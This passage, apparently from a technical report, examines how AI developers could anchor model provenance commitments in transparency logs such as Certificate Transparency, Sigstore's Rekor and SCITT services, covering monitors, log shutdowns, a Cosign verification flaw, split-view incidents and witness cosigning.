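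Without the operator's cooperation, anyone with a full copy of the altered log can hash its first six entries, find that the result isn't R6, and show others the two signed checkpoints and the list. These checks assume that everyone sees the same log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around them with a split view, showing different people different logs. Outside witnesses are meant to prevent this.

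### The delay between the promise and the entry

A log returns an SCT before it has to add the entry because certificate authorities don't want to wait. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) gives the usual deadline for adding the entry, called the maximum merge delay, as 24 hours. Until the entry is added, an attacker could use a fraudulent certificate while the website's owner searched the log and found nothing. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all logs added new entries within a few minutes, although Aas reports several incidents in which important logs missed their deadline.

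A dishonest log operator could also sign the promise and never add the entry. Anyone who holds the SCT can expose this once the deadline has passed, because the signed promise contradicts the log's list, but somebody has to check. A developer that received a promise on 1 October 2024 to add C could easily file it away and not discover that the entry was missing until the regulator's letter in 2026. It would then have the log operator's signed statement of the date, which is the same quality of evidence as a timestamp authority's token. An inclusion proof and a checkpoint, fetched the day after the promise, would be much stronger evidence.

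Browsers require promises from two log operators before they accept a certificate. If one promise were enough, a certificate authority and a single log operator could together produce a fraudulent certificate that browsers accepted and nobody else could see. With two promises required, both operators would have to cheat. The requirement also protects honest websites, because their certificates still work if one log fails and browsers stop trusting it.

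### Browser rules in 2026

Most websites deliver SCTs inside the certificate. For these, Chrome requires two SCTs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days and three if it is valid for longer. The SCTs must come from different logs run by at least two operators, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing when the browser checks. Until version 100, Chrome also required one SCT to come from a Google log. It dropped this rule once logs had become more reliable and it had ways of auditing SCTs.

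Mozilla later added the requirement to Firefox, starting with version 135 on desktop (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and version 145 on Android (MDN, *Certificate Transparency*). Firefox has the same thresholds of two and three SCTs. It recognises the logs on the list that Google's Chromium project publishes (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Google therefore largely decides which logs count in both browsers. Apple runs its own programme, which requires logs to be available 99% of the time and forbids them to show conflicting versions of the tree.

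One gap is that Chrome stops enforcing the rules on any copy of the browser that hasn't received a new log list for 70 days. Another, until 2026, was that a certificate authority could leave a certificate out of the logs without breaking Chrome's rules, although the browser would reject that certificate. DigiCert told its customers that Chrome's rules for certificate authorities required them to log every public website certificate, including test certificates, by 15 June 2026.

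Browsers reject unlogged certificates, and this has probably done more to fill the logs than any appeal to openness, because a website with an unlogged certificate loses most of its visitors. An AI developer that never logs a commitment faces no comparable loss unless a law, a regulator or a large customer requires an inclusion proof.

### The move to tile-based logs

Most logs used to follow RFC 6962, the 2013 specification. They kept the tree in a database, and a server calculated each proof on request. This became expensive as the web grew. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was paying almost a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its logs, according to Aas. It split them into six-month parts of 7 to 10 terabytes each. Programs that tried to read a whole log sometimes overloaded the database, so operators imposed limits that made reading very slow.

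A tile-based log publishes its tree as ordinary files, called tiles, of up to 256 hashes each. A full tile is 8 kilobytes and covers eight levels of the tree, so a checker needs only a handful of tiles even when the log has a billion entries. The checker downloads them and assembles the proof itself. *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, explains that this format doesn't change the hashes or the proofs. Because a finished tile never changes, any web cache can store copies, which makes the log cheaper to run and easier to read.

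The new logs also nearly eliminate the merge delay. They briefly hold each submission while they add a batch of entries to the tree, and only then return an SCT, which includes the entry's position. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set the maximum delay at one minute. The limit isn't zero because a log could assign a position before it publishes the tiles, and caches take time to update.

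The change was well under way but incomplete in 2026. Chrome at first required at least one SCT from an older log as a fallback. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement after three operators had new logs in service, and it no longer appears in Chrome's policy. Let's Encrypt switched its certificates to the new logs on 27 March 2026 (Valsorda, 2026, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*), while the other large certificate authorities still mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. In *Discussion*, Google's certificate authority said it expected to start using tile-based logs in the second half of the year, and Rob Stradling of Sectigo said Apple still required one SCT from an older log.

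Let's Encrypt's older logs stopped accepting entries in December 2025, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only tile-based logs as still running.

In *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*, McPherrin (2025) announced that two tile-based logs, Sycamore and Willow, were ready to replace the Oak logs, and that Let's Encrypt was looking into archiving the Oak logs as tiles.

Closures like this are a bigger problem for provenance records than for certificates, which expire fairly quickly. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice keep their documentation for ten years. Laurie and colleagues advise an operator that closes a log to publish a final checkpoint and keep the log online until its certificates have expired or appear in other logs. A developer that saved its inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the log's public key can still verify C after the log has gone, but nobody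 can obtain a new consistency proof unless someone kept a copy of the log.

### Who reads the logs

Consistency proofs show that an operator hasn't rewritten the list, but someone has to read the entries to find any that should never have been there. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes how Google's engineers check that logs are available and consistent and that operators keep their promises. The engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. They check how the logs behave, but only the owner of example.com knows which certificates it ordered.

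Few owners read the logs themselves, because Sun and colleagues put the volume at about 15 million new records a day in 2022. Most rely on a monitor, a service that copies the logs and lets people search them by domain name. Sun and colleagues tested six of these services for 52 days in early 2020. Every day they searched for the same 3,996 domains, and they found 964,050 different certificates in total. They combined the results from all six services into a reference list, then counted what each service had left out:

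| Monitor | Missed in at least one search | Missed every time | Days until nearly all late entries appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 |
| Google Monitor | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 |
| SSLMate Spotter | 32.2% | 0% | 2 |
| Entrust Search | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 |
| Facebook Monitor | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 |

Some of these figures look worse than they are. Most of SSLMate's omissions came from failed searches for two large domains, and the service displayed an error message each time, so users knew the results were incomplete. Other faults produced no error message. Entrust returned no more than 5,000 results for any search, and Facebook lost certificates when it split results across several pages. Facebook fixed the paging error but then capped its results at 10,000, oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates.

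An attacker could exploit such faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a fraudulent certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" wouldn't have appeared in a search for the usual spelling. The reference list can't include certificates that all six services missed, so the true figures may be higher. The test is also more than six years old, and the services have changed since. But an earlier study of 6,000 domains, which Sun and colleagues cite, had similar results, with monitors missing between 12.6% and 52.3% of certificates.

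The move to tiles may help monitors keep up, but it can also leave gaps in what some of them cover. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* says the monitor won't support tile-based logs, so its users won't see certificates that appear only there. The same piece disputes Let's Encrypt's costs, estimating that 20 terabytes of storage should cost about $27,600 a year. In the discussion of Valsorda's dashboard, John Schanck reported that Mozilla's system for tracking revoked certificates was also having trouble reading several older logs, including ones run by DigiCert and Google.

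For a provenance log, unreliable monitors would matter most for surplus commitments. A regulator needs only an old checkpoint to detect a substitution, but it needs a complete list of a developer's entries to find out whether the developer logged two contradictory totals. A search service that returned one and missed the other would give false reassurance. A provenance log would also have no equivalent of the domain owner, because outsiders could count a developer's commitments but only the developer would know what each contained.

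Even a company with every reason to watch the logs can miss what is in them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service. Fina said they were internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Three were still valid when Zhang (2025) described them on a public mailing list in *Incident Report*.

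Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells a monitoring service, admits that it "failed three times". Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filters couldn't handle the number of certificates it legitimately orders, and it had left alerts off for some of its own domains because too many of them were irrelevant. Staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders before acting on the third. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It called the detection lucky because most software that would have relied on the certificates doesn't require them to be logged, so Fina could have left them out of the logs.

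## Recording model provenance in Rekor and SCITT services

A developer can put its commitment in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, but not in a Certificate Transparency log. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Sigstore to the 2020 supply-chain attack on the software company SolarWinds. Programmers mostly use Sigstore to sign software, but since 2025 a few companies have used it to sign AI models.

### From identity token to log entry

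An ordinary digital signature depends on a private key that the signer has to protect for years, because anyone who steals it can sign in the owner's name. Sigstore avoids this by creating a new key for each signature and discarding it minutes later. When an engineer signs a file, these steps follow:

1. The engineer logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which returns a token confirming the engineer's email address.
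2. The signing software generates a private key for signing and a public key for checking. It signs the engineer's identity with the private key to prove that it has that key.
3. It sends the token, the public key and this proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the public key to the email address and typically expires after 10 minutes.
4. The software hashes the file and signs the hash.
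5. It sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which adds them to its Merkle tree and returns an inclusion proof.
6. The software puts the certificate, signature and proof in a small file called a bundle. It no longer needs the private key.

If the file is the salt followed by the provenance record, its SHA-256 hash is the commitment C, which Rekor publishes. The entry also exposes the signer's email address.

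A regulator that later receives the file and the bundle can check them without contacting Sigstore. It hashes the file, compares the result with the hash in the log entry, and checks the signature, the certificate and the inclusion proof. It also needs a trustworthy time for the signature, to confirm that the engineer signed during the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid.

A model usually consists of many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing the hash of every file in a manifest and signing the manifest once. Signing each file separately would complicate checking and could let the files become inconsistent. A customer who downloads only one version of the weights can still check just those files against the manifest.

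### The cost of signing a model

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed signing and logging as well as hashing, for nine open models on the 128-processor machine mentioned earlier. Four of the results are:

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing, signing and logging (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 | 167.36 | 168.26 |
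| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 |

Signing and logging added between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds for each of the nine models, most of it spent waiting for Rekor. Hashing takes far longer for big models. The 405B model is 76 times the size of the 8B model but took about 1,850 times as long to hash, because it doesn't fit in the machine's 240 gigabytes of memory, so the program has to read it from disk. Verification requires the same hashing and adds only about 6 milliseconds.

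This overhead is low enough for a developer to anchor checkpoints during training as well as the finished model. In another test, hashing a one-terabyte file took 800 seconds and saving it took 4,151 seconds, so hashing every checkpoint would add roughly a fifth to the saving time.

### Committing to the training data

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers use the zero-knowledge set mentioned earlier to commit to their training data, because a signature on a finished model doesn't show what went into it.

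Every possible item has a fixed place in a Merkle tree, and the developer shows that a novel is absent by proving that its place is empty. In an alphabetical tree, this proof would reveal the neighbouring items. The proposed version uses a secret key and a verifiable random function to calculate places that look random, and it stores a salted commitment in each item's place instead of the item itself. The function also produces a proof that the developer calculated the place correctly. Without that proof, the developer could point to any empty place and claim that the novel belonged there.

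In their test, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each later proof took tens of microseconds. The test ran out of memory beyond that size. They think billions of items would be feasible with disk storage, because the software they used was developed for WhatsApp, which has two billion users.

The proof covers only exact bytes. If the developer's cleaning software removed the page numbers from a novel or cut it into 500 passages, the publisher's file would not be in the tree, and the developer could truthfully prove that it was absent. To get a useful answer, the novelist or an auditor would have to process the book the same way before asking.

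The commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the listed data, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest showing a proof of training to someone trusted to see the data, such as a regulator, or having secure hardware compute the commitment. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training process, but no such proof had yet scaled to large models.

Another approach is to let someone else run the training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform to which a developer uploads data, a model and settings, but no code of its own. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs, outputs and logs, and signs the resulting record. The developer can't supply a false list of training data, because the platform hashes the files it actually uses. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back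 such a service. But the prototype handles only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, so a developer training a frontier model with its own code on its own chips couldn't use it.

### Signed models without log entries

Few publishers signed their models before 2025. Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, let publishers sign with keys they managed themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies showing that fewer than 2% of its models were signed this way. Sigstore released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and announced it in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced a common format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

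The format allows Sigstore signatures but doesn't require them, and two of the main adopters, NVIDIA and IBM, have chosen other methods. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs with a private key, and customers check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. IBM released its first signed Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, according to Crouse (2025), *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives instructions that use Sigstore for Granite 4.2 and earlier, and a certificate chain from DigiCert from Granite 5.0 onwards. IBM still calls model signing experimental.

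In both cases, customers can tell whether somebody has altered the model since the company signed it. But their checks don't involve a public log, so the company could sign two different versions and show them to different customers. The signature also doesn't prove when it was made. It can therefore show who made a provenance record, but it can't serve as an anchor for that record.

Google's model-sharing site Kaggle tried a prototype that automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity and recorded every signing in Sigstore's log, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Publishers kept using the same upload tools. Automatic signing probably has a better chance of wide adoption than asking each publisher to learn a signing tool, given what happened at Hugging Face.

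Most of this activity concerns the finished files, not how the developer made them. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes a claim about a model's integrity (these are the files we released) from a claim about its provenance (we made it from these inputs by this process). The software it recommends supports signed integrity claims, with support for signed provenance claims planned for later releases. The Coalition also advises signing at the end of training as well as at publication, since an insider could change the model in between.

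### What Rekor v2 keeps

Rekor v2 stores less than its predecessor, and Sigstore reduced its entry types to two. A hashedrekord entry holds a file's hash, its signature and the key or certificate needed to verify the signature. A dsse entry is for an attestation, which is a signed statement about a file, such as how a developer built it. Rekor v2 doesn't store the attestation itself. It also has no search index and doesn't issue signed timestamps.

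Sigstore later changed its software so that attestations also go into the log as hashedrekord entries. Until then, the software sent the whole attestation to Rekor for processing, even though Rekor didn't keep it. The older method therefore shows the text of a confidential provenance record to the log's operator. A developer needs recent software to avoid this. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the documentation for its AICR software project, warns that versions of Sigstore's signing tool Cosign before 3.1.0 still create the old type of entry.

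Sigstore has postponed its plan to move everyone to Rekor v2. Its public service will keep Rekor v1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly because v2 would break some existing software and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will break it again. Both logs are running, and developers can choose v2.

Outsiders can realistically read the whole log in Rekor v2, which is one reason to choose it. NVIDIA wanted to watch for signatures somebody else had made in AICR's name. Rekor v1 couldn't search for the kind of identity AICR uses, so NVIDIA would have had to read every entry, and it measured its reading speed at about 50 times slower than the log's growth. Reading v2 is about a hundred times faster because its entries come in files of 256. A regulator looking for surplus commitments would also have to read every entry, or rely on somebody who has, unless the log had an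 index.

Sigstore splits Rekor v2 into shards, separate logs used one after another to keep each to a manageable size. According to Sigstore's *rekor-tiles*, a new shard will start about every six months, while NVIDIA's documentation describes yearly shards. Shortly after a new shard opens, Sigstore freezes the old one so that nobody can add to it. NVIDIA says the frozen shard remains as an archive of static files. Sigstore says it will eventually shut down the 2025 instance and advises users to store inclusion proofs with their files instead of relying on the log to supply them later.

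### Evidence for a check ten years later

A developer that anchors a record in 2026 and has to defend it in 2036 could have about 20 shards between its entry and the current one. Rekor will have kept, at most, a hash, a signature and a certificate. The developer should therefore keep:

- the exact file it signed, including the salt, and the full text of any attestation;
- the bundle, with the certificate, signature, log entry, inclusion proof and checkpoint;
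- the timestamp authority's token, if the bundle doesn't already include it;
- the public keys of Fulcio, the timestamp authority and the Rekor shard, as Sigstore distributed them in 2026;
- a working copy of the verification software, or at least the specifications for the file formats.

Apart from the record and the software, this evidence is small enough to email, so the developer could give the regulator a copy on the day of anchoring. Either way, the regulator should get the public keys from Sigstore at that time, because a developer supplying them ten years later could substitute its own keys and a fabricated log.

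The last item is easy to overlook, but verification software has already changed enough in a year to cause compatibility problems. NVIDIA says that Cosign releases before 3.0.1 can't read a Rekor v2 proof, and that no released version of Sigstore's Go library can verify the attestation entries that older versions of Cosign create.

The signatures may also become unsafe before 2036. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that works on the project, explains that most of Sigstore relies on a single signature method, ECDSA with the P-256 curve. A large quantum computer could break this method, and somebody who had one in 2035 could forge a certificate, timestamp and checkpoint all dated 2026. Quantum-resistant replacements exist, but OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) lists one with signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with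 about 70 bytes for ECDSA.

The developer can protect its evidence by having a timestamp authority stamp the whole bundle with a quantum-resistant signature before the old signature scheme is broken. This is easier than replacing a broken hash function, which requires the original record. If SHA-256 is still sound, C still fixes the record, and the new stamp only has to show that the old signatures existed before anyone could forge them. A regulator that holds the bundle can get the new stamp without the developer's help.

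### CVE-2026-22703: a valid entry for the wrong file

Even with a good log and a complete bundle, verification can fail if the software skips a step. NVD's *CVE-2026-22703 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes such a mistake in Cosign. The tool checked that a bundle contained a genuine Rekor entry, but somebody could craft a bundle with a genuine entry for a different file, and Cosign would accept it even if the entry's hash, signature and public key all failed to match.

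The database describes an attacker who has stolen somebody's identity or signing key and wants to hide what they sign with it. The attacker could attach an unrelated log entry to a signature, which would then pass verification without appearing in the log, so the key's owner couldn't find it there.

A dishonest developer already has its own key. Suppose it logged a true total of 1.2×10^25 operations in Rekor v1 in October 2024, but kept the private key that it should have discarded. In 2026 it writes a false record with a total of 8×10^24, signs it with the old key, and attaches the old certificate and log entry. A vulnerable copy of Cosign could confirm that the signature matches the certificate and that the log entry dates from October 2024, but it wouldn't detect that the entry contains the hash of the true record. The developer would have replaced the record without changing the log,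 so every consistency proof would still pass.

Sigstore fixed the flaw in Cosign versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. Only version 2 was vulnerable under its default settings. GitLab's advisory says the project had fixed the flaw once before, then accidentally reintroduced it while reorganising the code. Corgea's *Improper Certificate Validation in Cosign* describes a similar flaw from 2022, when Cosign accepted a valid log bundle copied to a different signature.

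A regulator can guard against this kind of mistake by hashing the record with an ordinary tool and comparing the result with the log entry. Checking with two independently written verifiers would also help. Requiring a separate timestamp on the signature would defeat the trick with the old key, because the new signature would have a timestamp from 2026.

### Signed statements and registration policies in SCITT

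Rekor is a particular log whose operators set its rules for software signing. An AI regulator might want different rules about who can submit entries and what they must contain. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a general design for such logs. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9943 in March 2026. A year earlier, Meiklejohn and colleagues had chosen Sigstore over SCITT, partly because SCITT was still at an early stage. The standard, by Birkholz and colleagues, defines message formats and the duties of a log service, but someone still has to run the service.

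An entry begins as a signed statement. Its header names the issuer (here, the developer) and the subject (for example, "Model 7, training computation"). The rest of the statement is the content, which would be C for a provenance record, and the developer's signature. If the content is too large or too sensitive to send, the developer can sign a statement about its hash instead.

The service checks the signature and then applies its registration policy, a set of conditions that every statement must meet. It must record the policy in its own log and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. An operator can change the policy at any time, but the log will show which version applied to each statement.

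Such a policy could make surplus commitments harder. If developers must state the model and training stage in the header, the service could reject a second statement about the same stage unless the developer marks it as a correction. The standard recommends that issuers use the same subject when they register new information about the same item, so that readers can find the whole history, but it leaves stricter rules to each operator. Without such rules, a dishonest developer could register 8×10^24 under one subject and 1.2×10^25 under another, and a reader who searched for either subject would find only one total.

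The service must add the statement to its log before it issues a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. This makes the receipt stronger evidence than an older Certificate Transparency log's promise to add an entry. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

### Several services and restricted readers

A developer can register the same signed statement with several services and attach all the receipts to it, which protects against the failure of any one service. For example, if someone steals the key that a service uses to sign receipts, the standard allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft. An honest developer's entry made after that point would disappear and its receipt would become useless, but a receipt from another service would still be valid.

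If there are several services, a developer could also cheat by registering the lower total with one and the higher total with another. Both services would have behaved correctly and kept consistent logs. The standard lets a reader accept a statement based on a single receipt from a service the reader trusts, so a regulator would have to name the services it accepts and check all of them for other statements from the same developer.

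Birkholz and colleagues describe transparency as depending on a publicly available record, but elsewhere they say that anyone "with access to the Transparency Service" may inspect it. An operator could therefore restrict who reads the log. For instance, the EU's AI Office could commission a service that accepts commitments from developers but lets only the Office's staff and approved auditors read the log.

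This arrangement lies between a public log and a confidential filing. As with a filing, rivals couldn't see which companies had submitted commitments or how often. But the developer would have a receipt that anyone could check with the service's public key. If a clerk replaced the entry, an auditor with access could rebuild the tree from the current list and find that it no longer matched the receipt.

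The restriction also means fewer people can check for tampering. The standard requires receipts to support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so auditors of some services might have to recheck the entire list to see whether the operator had changed it. A novelist or customer without access could use the receipt to verify that the service had registered C, but couldn't tell whether the developer had also registered something that contradicted it.

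## Split views and how witnesses prevent them

Inclusion and consistency proofs can't by themselves expose a split view, in which different people see different versions of a log. Laurie therefore wrote in a draft of the second version of Certificate Transparency that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Later designs reduce the need for this trust by having outsiders, called witnesses, sign each checkpoint.

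### Two trees and one inclusion proof

In the earlier example of an eight-entry log, the sixth entry is C, the commitment to the true total of 1.2×10^25 operations. The developer wants to show C to investors and C′, the commitment to 8×10^24 operations, to the regulator, and the log operator agrees to help.

The operator keeps one tree for the public, with C in sixth place, and another for the regulator, with C′ there. It adds everyone else's entries to both trees, so only the hashes above the sixth entry differ:

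| | Public tree | Regulator's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth entry | C | C′ |
| Hash of the sixth entry | L6 | L6′ |
| Hash of entries 5 and 6 together | P3 | P3′ |
| Root with six entries | R6 | R6′ |
| Root with eight entries | R8 | R8′ |
| Inclusion proof for the sixth entry | L5, P4, Q1 | L5, P4, Q1 |
| Consistency proof from six entries to eight | Q1, P3, P4 | Q1, P3′, P4 |

The two inclusion proofs are identical, because none of the three hashes depends on the sixth entry. An investor who starts from C computes R8, the regulator who starts from C′ computes R8′, and the operator has signed both roots. The consistency proofs also pass, and even a checkpoint from before the sixth entry doesn't reveal the split, because both trees extend it correctly.

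The operator then has to keep the two sides apart permanently. Every later root depends on either P3 or P3′, so the trees can never merge. If the regulator comes across a single public checkpoint even ten years later, the operator won't be able to link it to the regulator's own with a consistency proof. Two checkpoints of the same size with different roots prove the fraud to anyone, because both have the operator's signature, but they don't show which tree is honest.

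The operator may not need to publish a second tree to keep the sides apart. With a second tree, it would have to recognise the regulator's staff every time they read the log, including an auditor working from home, which sounds difficult. Instead, it can sign one checkpoint with the root R8′ and give it to the developer, who puts it in the bundle with C′ and the inclusion proof. A regulator who checks the bundle offline, as Sigstore allows, will find nothing wrong. To catch this, the regulator would have to fetch the log's current checkpoint over a connection that the operator can't recognise, then ask for a consistency proof.

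Someone who steals the log's signing key can also create split views without the operator knowing, as *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out. The paper estimates that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency for chosen victims with the keys of one certificate authority and two logs. Even without a log, a developer could deceive two agencies by filing a different commitment with each.

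### Gossip and client audits

The original plan for detecting split views was gossip, in which people who use a log exchange the checkpoints they have received. In the example, one email from an investor to the regulator would expose the operator, but somebody has to send it through a channel the operator doesn't control.

*Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, reviews how well gossip works on a large scale. Chuat and colleagues simulated it using records of real internet traffic, with 0.1% of parties taking part. After 24 hours, only 11% of users had a checkpoint signed during that period. Oxford and colleagues assumed that everyone took part. After 20 rounds, every user had received the latest checkpoint, but the chance of detecting a split view was still only 40%.

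Gossip also detects a split view only after someone has relied on the false version. That may be too late for a browser user, because the attacker has already read their email. The delay matters less for a provenance record, since a regulator that learns of the fraud a month later can reopen the case.

Hardly anyone used gossip. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, quote an earlier finding that there was "next to no deployment in the wild". They blame the designs, which needed changes to internet infrastructure, communication between many different parties, or a blockchain. Apple uses a form of gossip in iMessage but sends it through its own servers. Brorsson and colleagues object that Apple could give a victim false encryption keys and then alter the gossip in transit.

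Browsers have made more progress in checking individual certificates. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* describes Chrome's SCT auditing, which checks certificates that browsers have encountered so that Google can discover fraudulent ones its own logs never received.

Gossip would probably be easier for a provenance log, which might have a few dozen regular readers instead of billions of browsers. A regulator, some auditors and a newspaper could email each other a checkpoint every week. But they would have to keep doing this for years, even though there would probably never be anything wrong.

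Meiklejohn and colleagues also wanted users to be able to audit a log themselves. Most designs rely on auditors to read the whole log, but users cannot confirm that the auditors do so. Reading it all themselves is impractical for users who care about only a few entries.

Their system, Mog, gives each name its own small log of values. A map links names to their logs, and whenever the map changes, the operator adds the map's new root hash to one overall log. If the name is "Model 7, training computation", the regulator can check that that name's log has only grown in every version of the map since the last audit, without reading the entries for any other model.

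This prevents what the paper calls an oscillation attack. Suppose the operator lists C′ under that name, switches to C for the afternoon when an investor looks it up, and then switches back. A regulator who checked only the current value would see C′ before and after. An audit would fail because it also covers the versions in between. But the investor and the regulator still need the same checkpoint of the overall log, so Meiklejohn and colleagues also designed a witness protocol.

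### Conflicting trees at Izenpe, Venafi and Trust Asia

Split views have happened in real logs. Brorsson and colleagues cite three incidents in Certificate Transparency, and the original reports attribute all three to mistakes by the log operators.

Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, used the same signing key for its production log and a separate test log. Browsers identify a log by its key, so they couldn't tell which of the two had promised to include a certificate. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, demonstrated the problem by submitting a certificate to the test log. The test log added it as entry 17,891 and returned a promise that was also valid for the production log, but the certificate did not appear in the production log within the 24-hour limit. An attacker could have hidden a fraudulent certificate this way, since fewer people were watching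 the test log.

Izenpe replied that it had set up the test log for customers who had trouble connecting to the main one, and admitted that reusing the key was wrong. Chrome withdrew its approval from 30 May 2016. Sleevi (2016) described the fault in the notice, *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, as two conflicting views of the tree caused by the shared key.

Venafi's log broke during an Amazon storage outage on 28 February 2017. Its backups began to fail at 17:38, while the log grew to 90,167 entries. Amazon's software later shut down the server. At 22:22 the log restored its last good backup, which was outdated, and signed a checkpoint for a conflicting tree with 90,161 entries. Venafi noticed about two minutes after publishing the checkpoint, but nine monitors had already downloaded it. Ayer (2017) posted the bad checkpoint next to a later one in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* and showed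 that the log couldn't prove the two consistent.

Participants then discussed whether a log can recover from such a mistake. Ben Laurie argued that Chrome should keep the log if Venafi could show that it now contained every certificate in the bad tree, even in a different order. Ayer replied that monitoring software would continue to raise an alarm whenever it encountered the bad checkpoint, and that making it ignore one would require a new system for revoking checkpoints. Chrome removed the log effective 28 March, as announced in *Upcoming Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2017).

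Trust Asia made its mistake while running stress tests on a copy of its production system. It accidentally connected a test machine to the production system, and some production data ended up in the test database. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported a checkpoint from 4 November 2020 with 228,935 entries and the wrong root. Another observer's records showed that the log had passed that size two weeks earlier, and that it had signed a checkpoint with 454,600 entries a third of a second after the bad one. Trust Asia had to ask Ayer how to reproduce the finding. Chrome retired two of Trust Asia's logs. O'Brien (2020), in *Retiring TrustAsia Log2020 and Log2021*, expected this to have little effect because neither log was in full use yet.

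We can learn little from these cases about how common deliberate split views are. Venafi and Trust Asia each gave both trees to the same monitors, and Izenpe's two logs were online for anyone to compare. A competent attacker would show the false tree to one victim alone, so monitors would see only the honest tree.

In two other incidents, logs missed their promised deadlines for adding certificates rather than presenting conflicting trees. StartCom, which Mozilla had stopped trusting over backdated certificates, failed to add numerous certificates to its log on time. O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, reported that some appeared to have been added again months later without disclosure, which suggested an attempt to fill the gaps afterwards. This looks worse than the three split views, although it doesn't prove that StartCom meant to hide anything. Google's Aviator log was only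 about 2.2 hours late with its entries. A contributor to *Google Aviator incident under investigation* argued that the harm was small because all the entries were eventually added, so the log could not have hidden a bad certificate for longer than that.

This kind of accident can also harm honest developers. If a log operator restores an old backup, a developer's proof from the previous afternoon may no longer connect to the log's current tree, and the regulator may suspect the developer.

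### Witness cosigning

With gossip, people compare checkpoints after accepting them. Under witness cosigning, they accept a checkpoint only after enough independent witnesses have signed it, so anyone trying to deceive them with a false checkpoint must first get those signatures.

Syta and colleagues designed a version called CoSi for very large groups. Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow, so CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree and combines their signatures on the way up:

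1. The log operator sends the new statement down the tree, and the witnesses check it.
2. Each witness picks a random secret for this round and sends up a value derived from it. The witness above adds its own value and passes the result on.
3. The operator hashes the combined value together with the statement and sends the hash back down.
4. Each witness answers with its part of the signature, and the parts combine into one signature of less than 100 bytes.

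In tests of CoSi, 8,000 witnesses with simulated delays of 200 milliseconds signed a statement in about two seconds, and the largest test used 33,000 witnesses. Collecting individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency log required a change of only 315 lines of code.

Brorsson and colleagues report that later research has broken CoSi's method of combining signatures. Current systems avoid this problem by returning to separate signatures, which are practical for a few dozen witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed that approach in 2020. In their design, witnesses never communicate with each other, and whoever relies on the log collects the signatures and decides how many are enough. In simulations with delays of 100 milliseconds, a new checkpoint reached the required number of witnesses in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds under two sets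 of assumptions, and in about three seconds when a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the honest ones were often offline.

Most new logs follow specifications from C2SP, a project that publishes shared cryptographic formats. They have the log collect the signatures, so the regulator doesn't need to contact any witnesses. Suppose a witness last signed the public checkpoint with six entries, and the log now has eight:

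1. The operator signs a checkpoint with eight entries and the root R8. It sends this to the witness with a consistency proof from six entries.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature, confirms that six is the size it last signed, and checks the proof against the root R6 that it saved.
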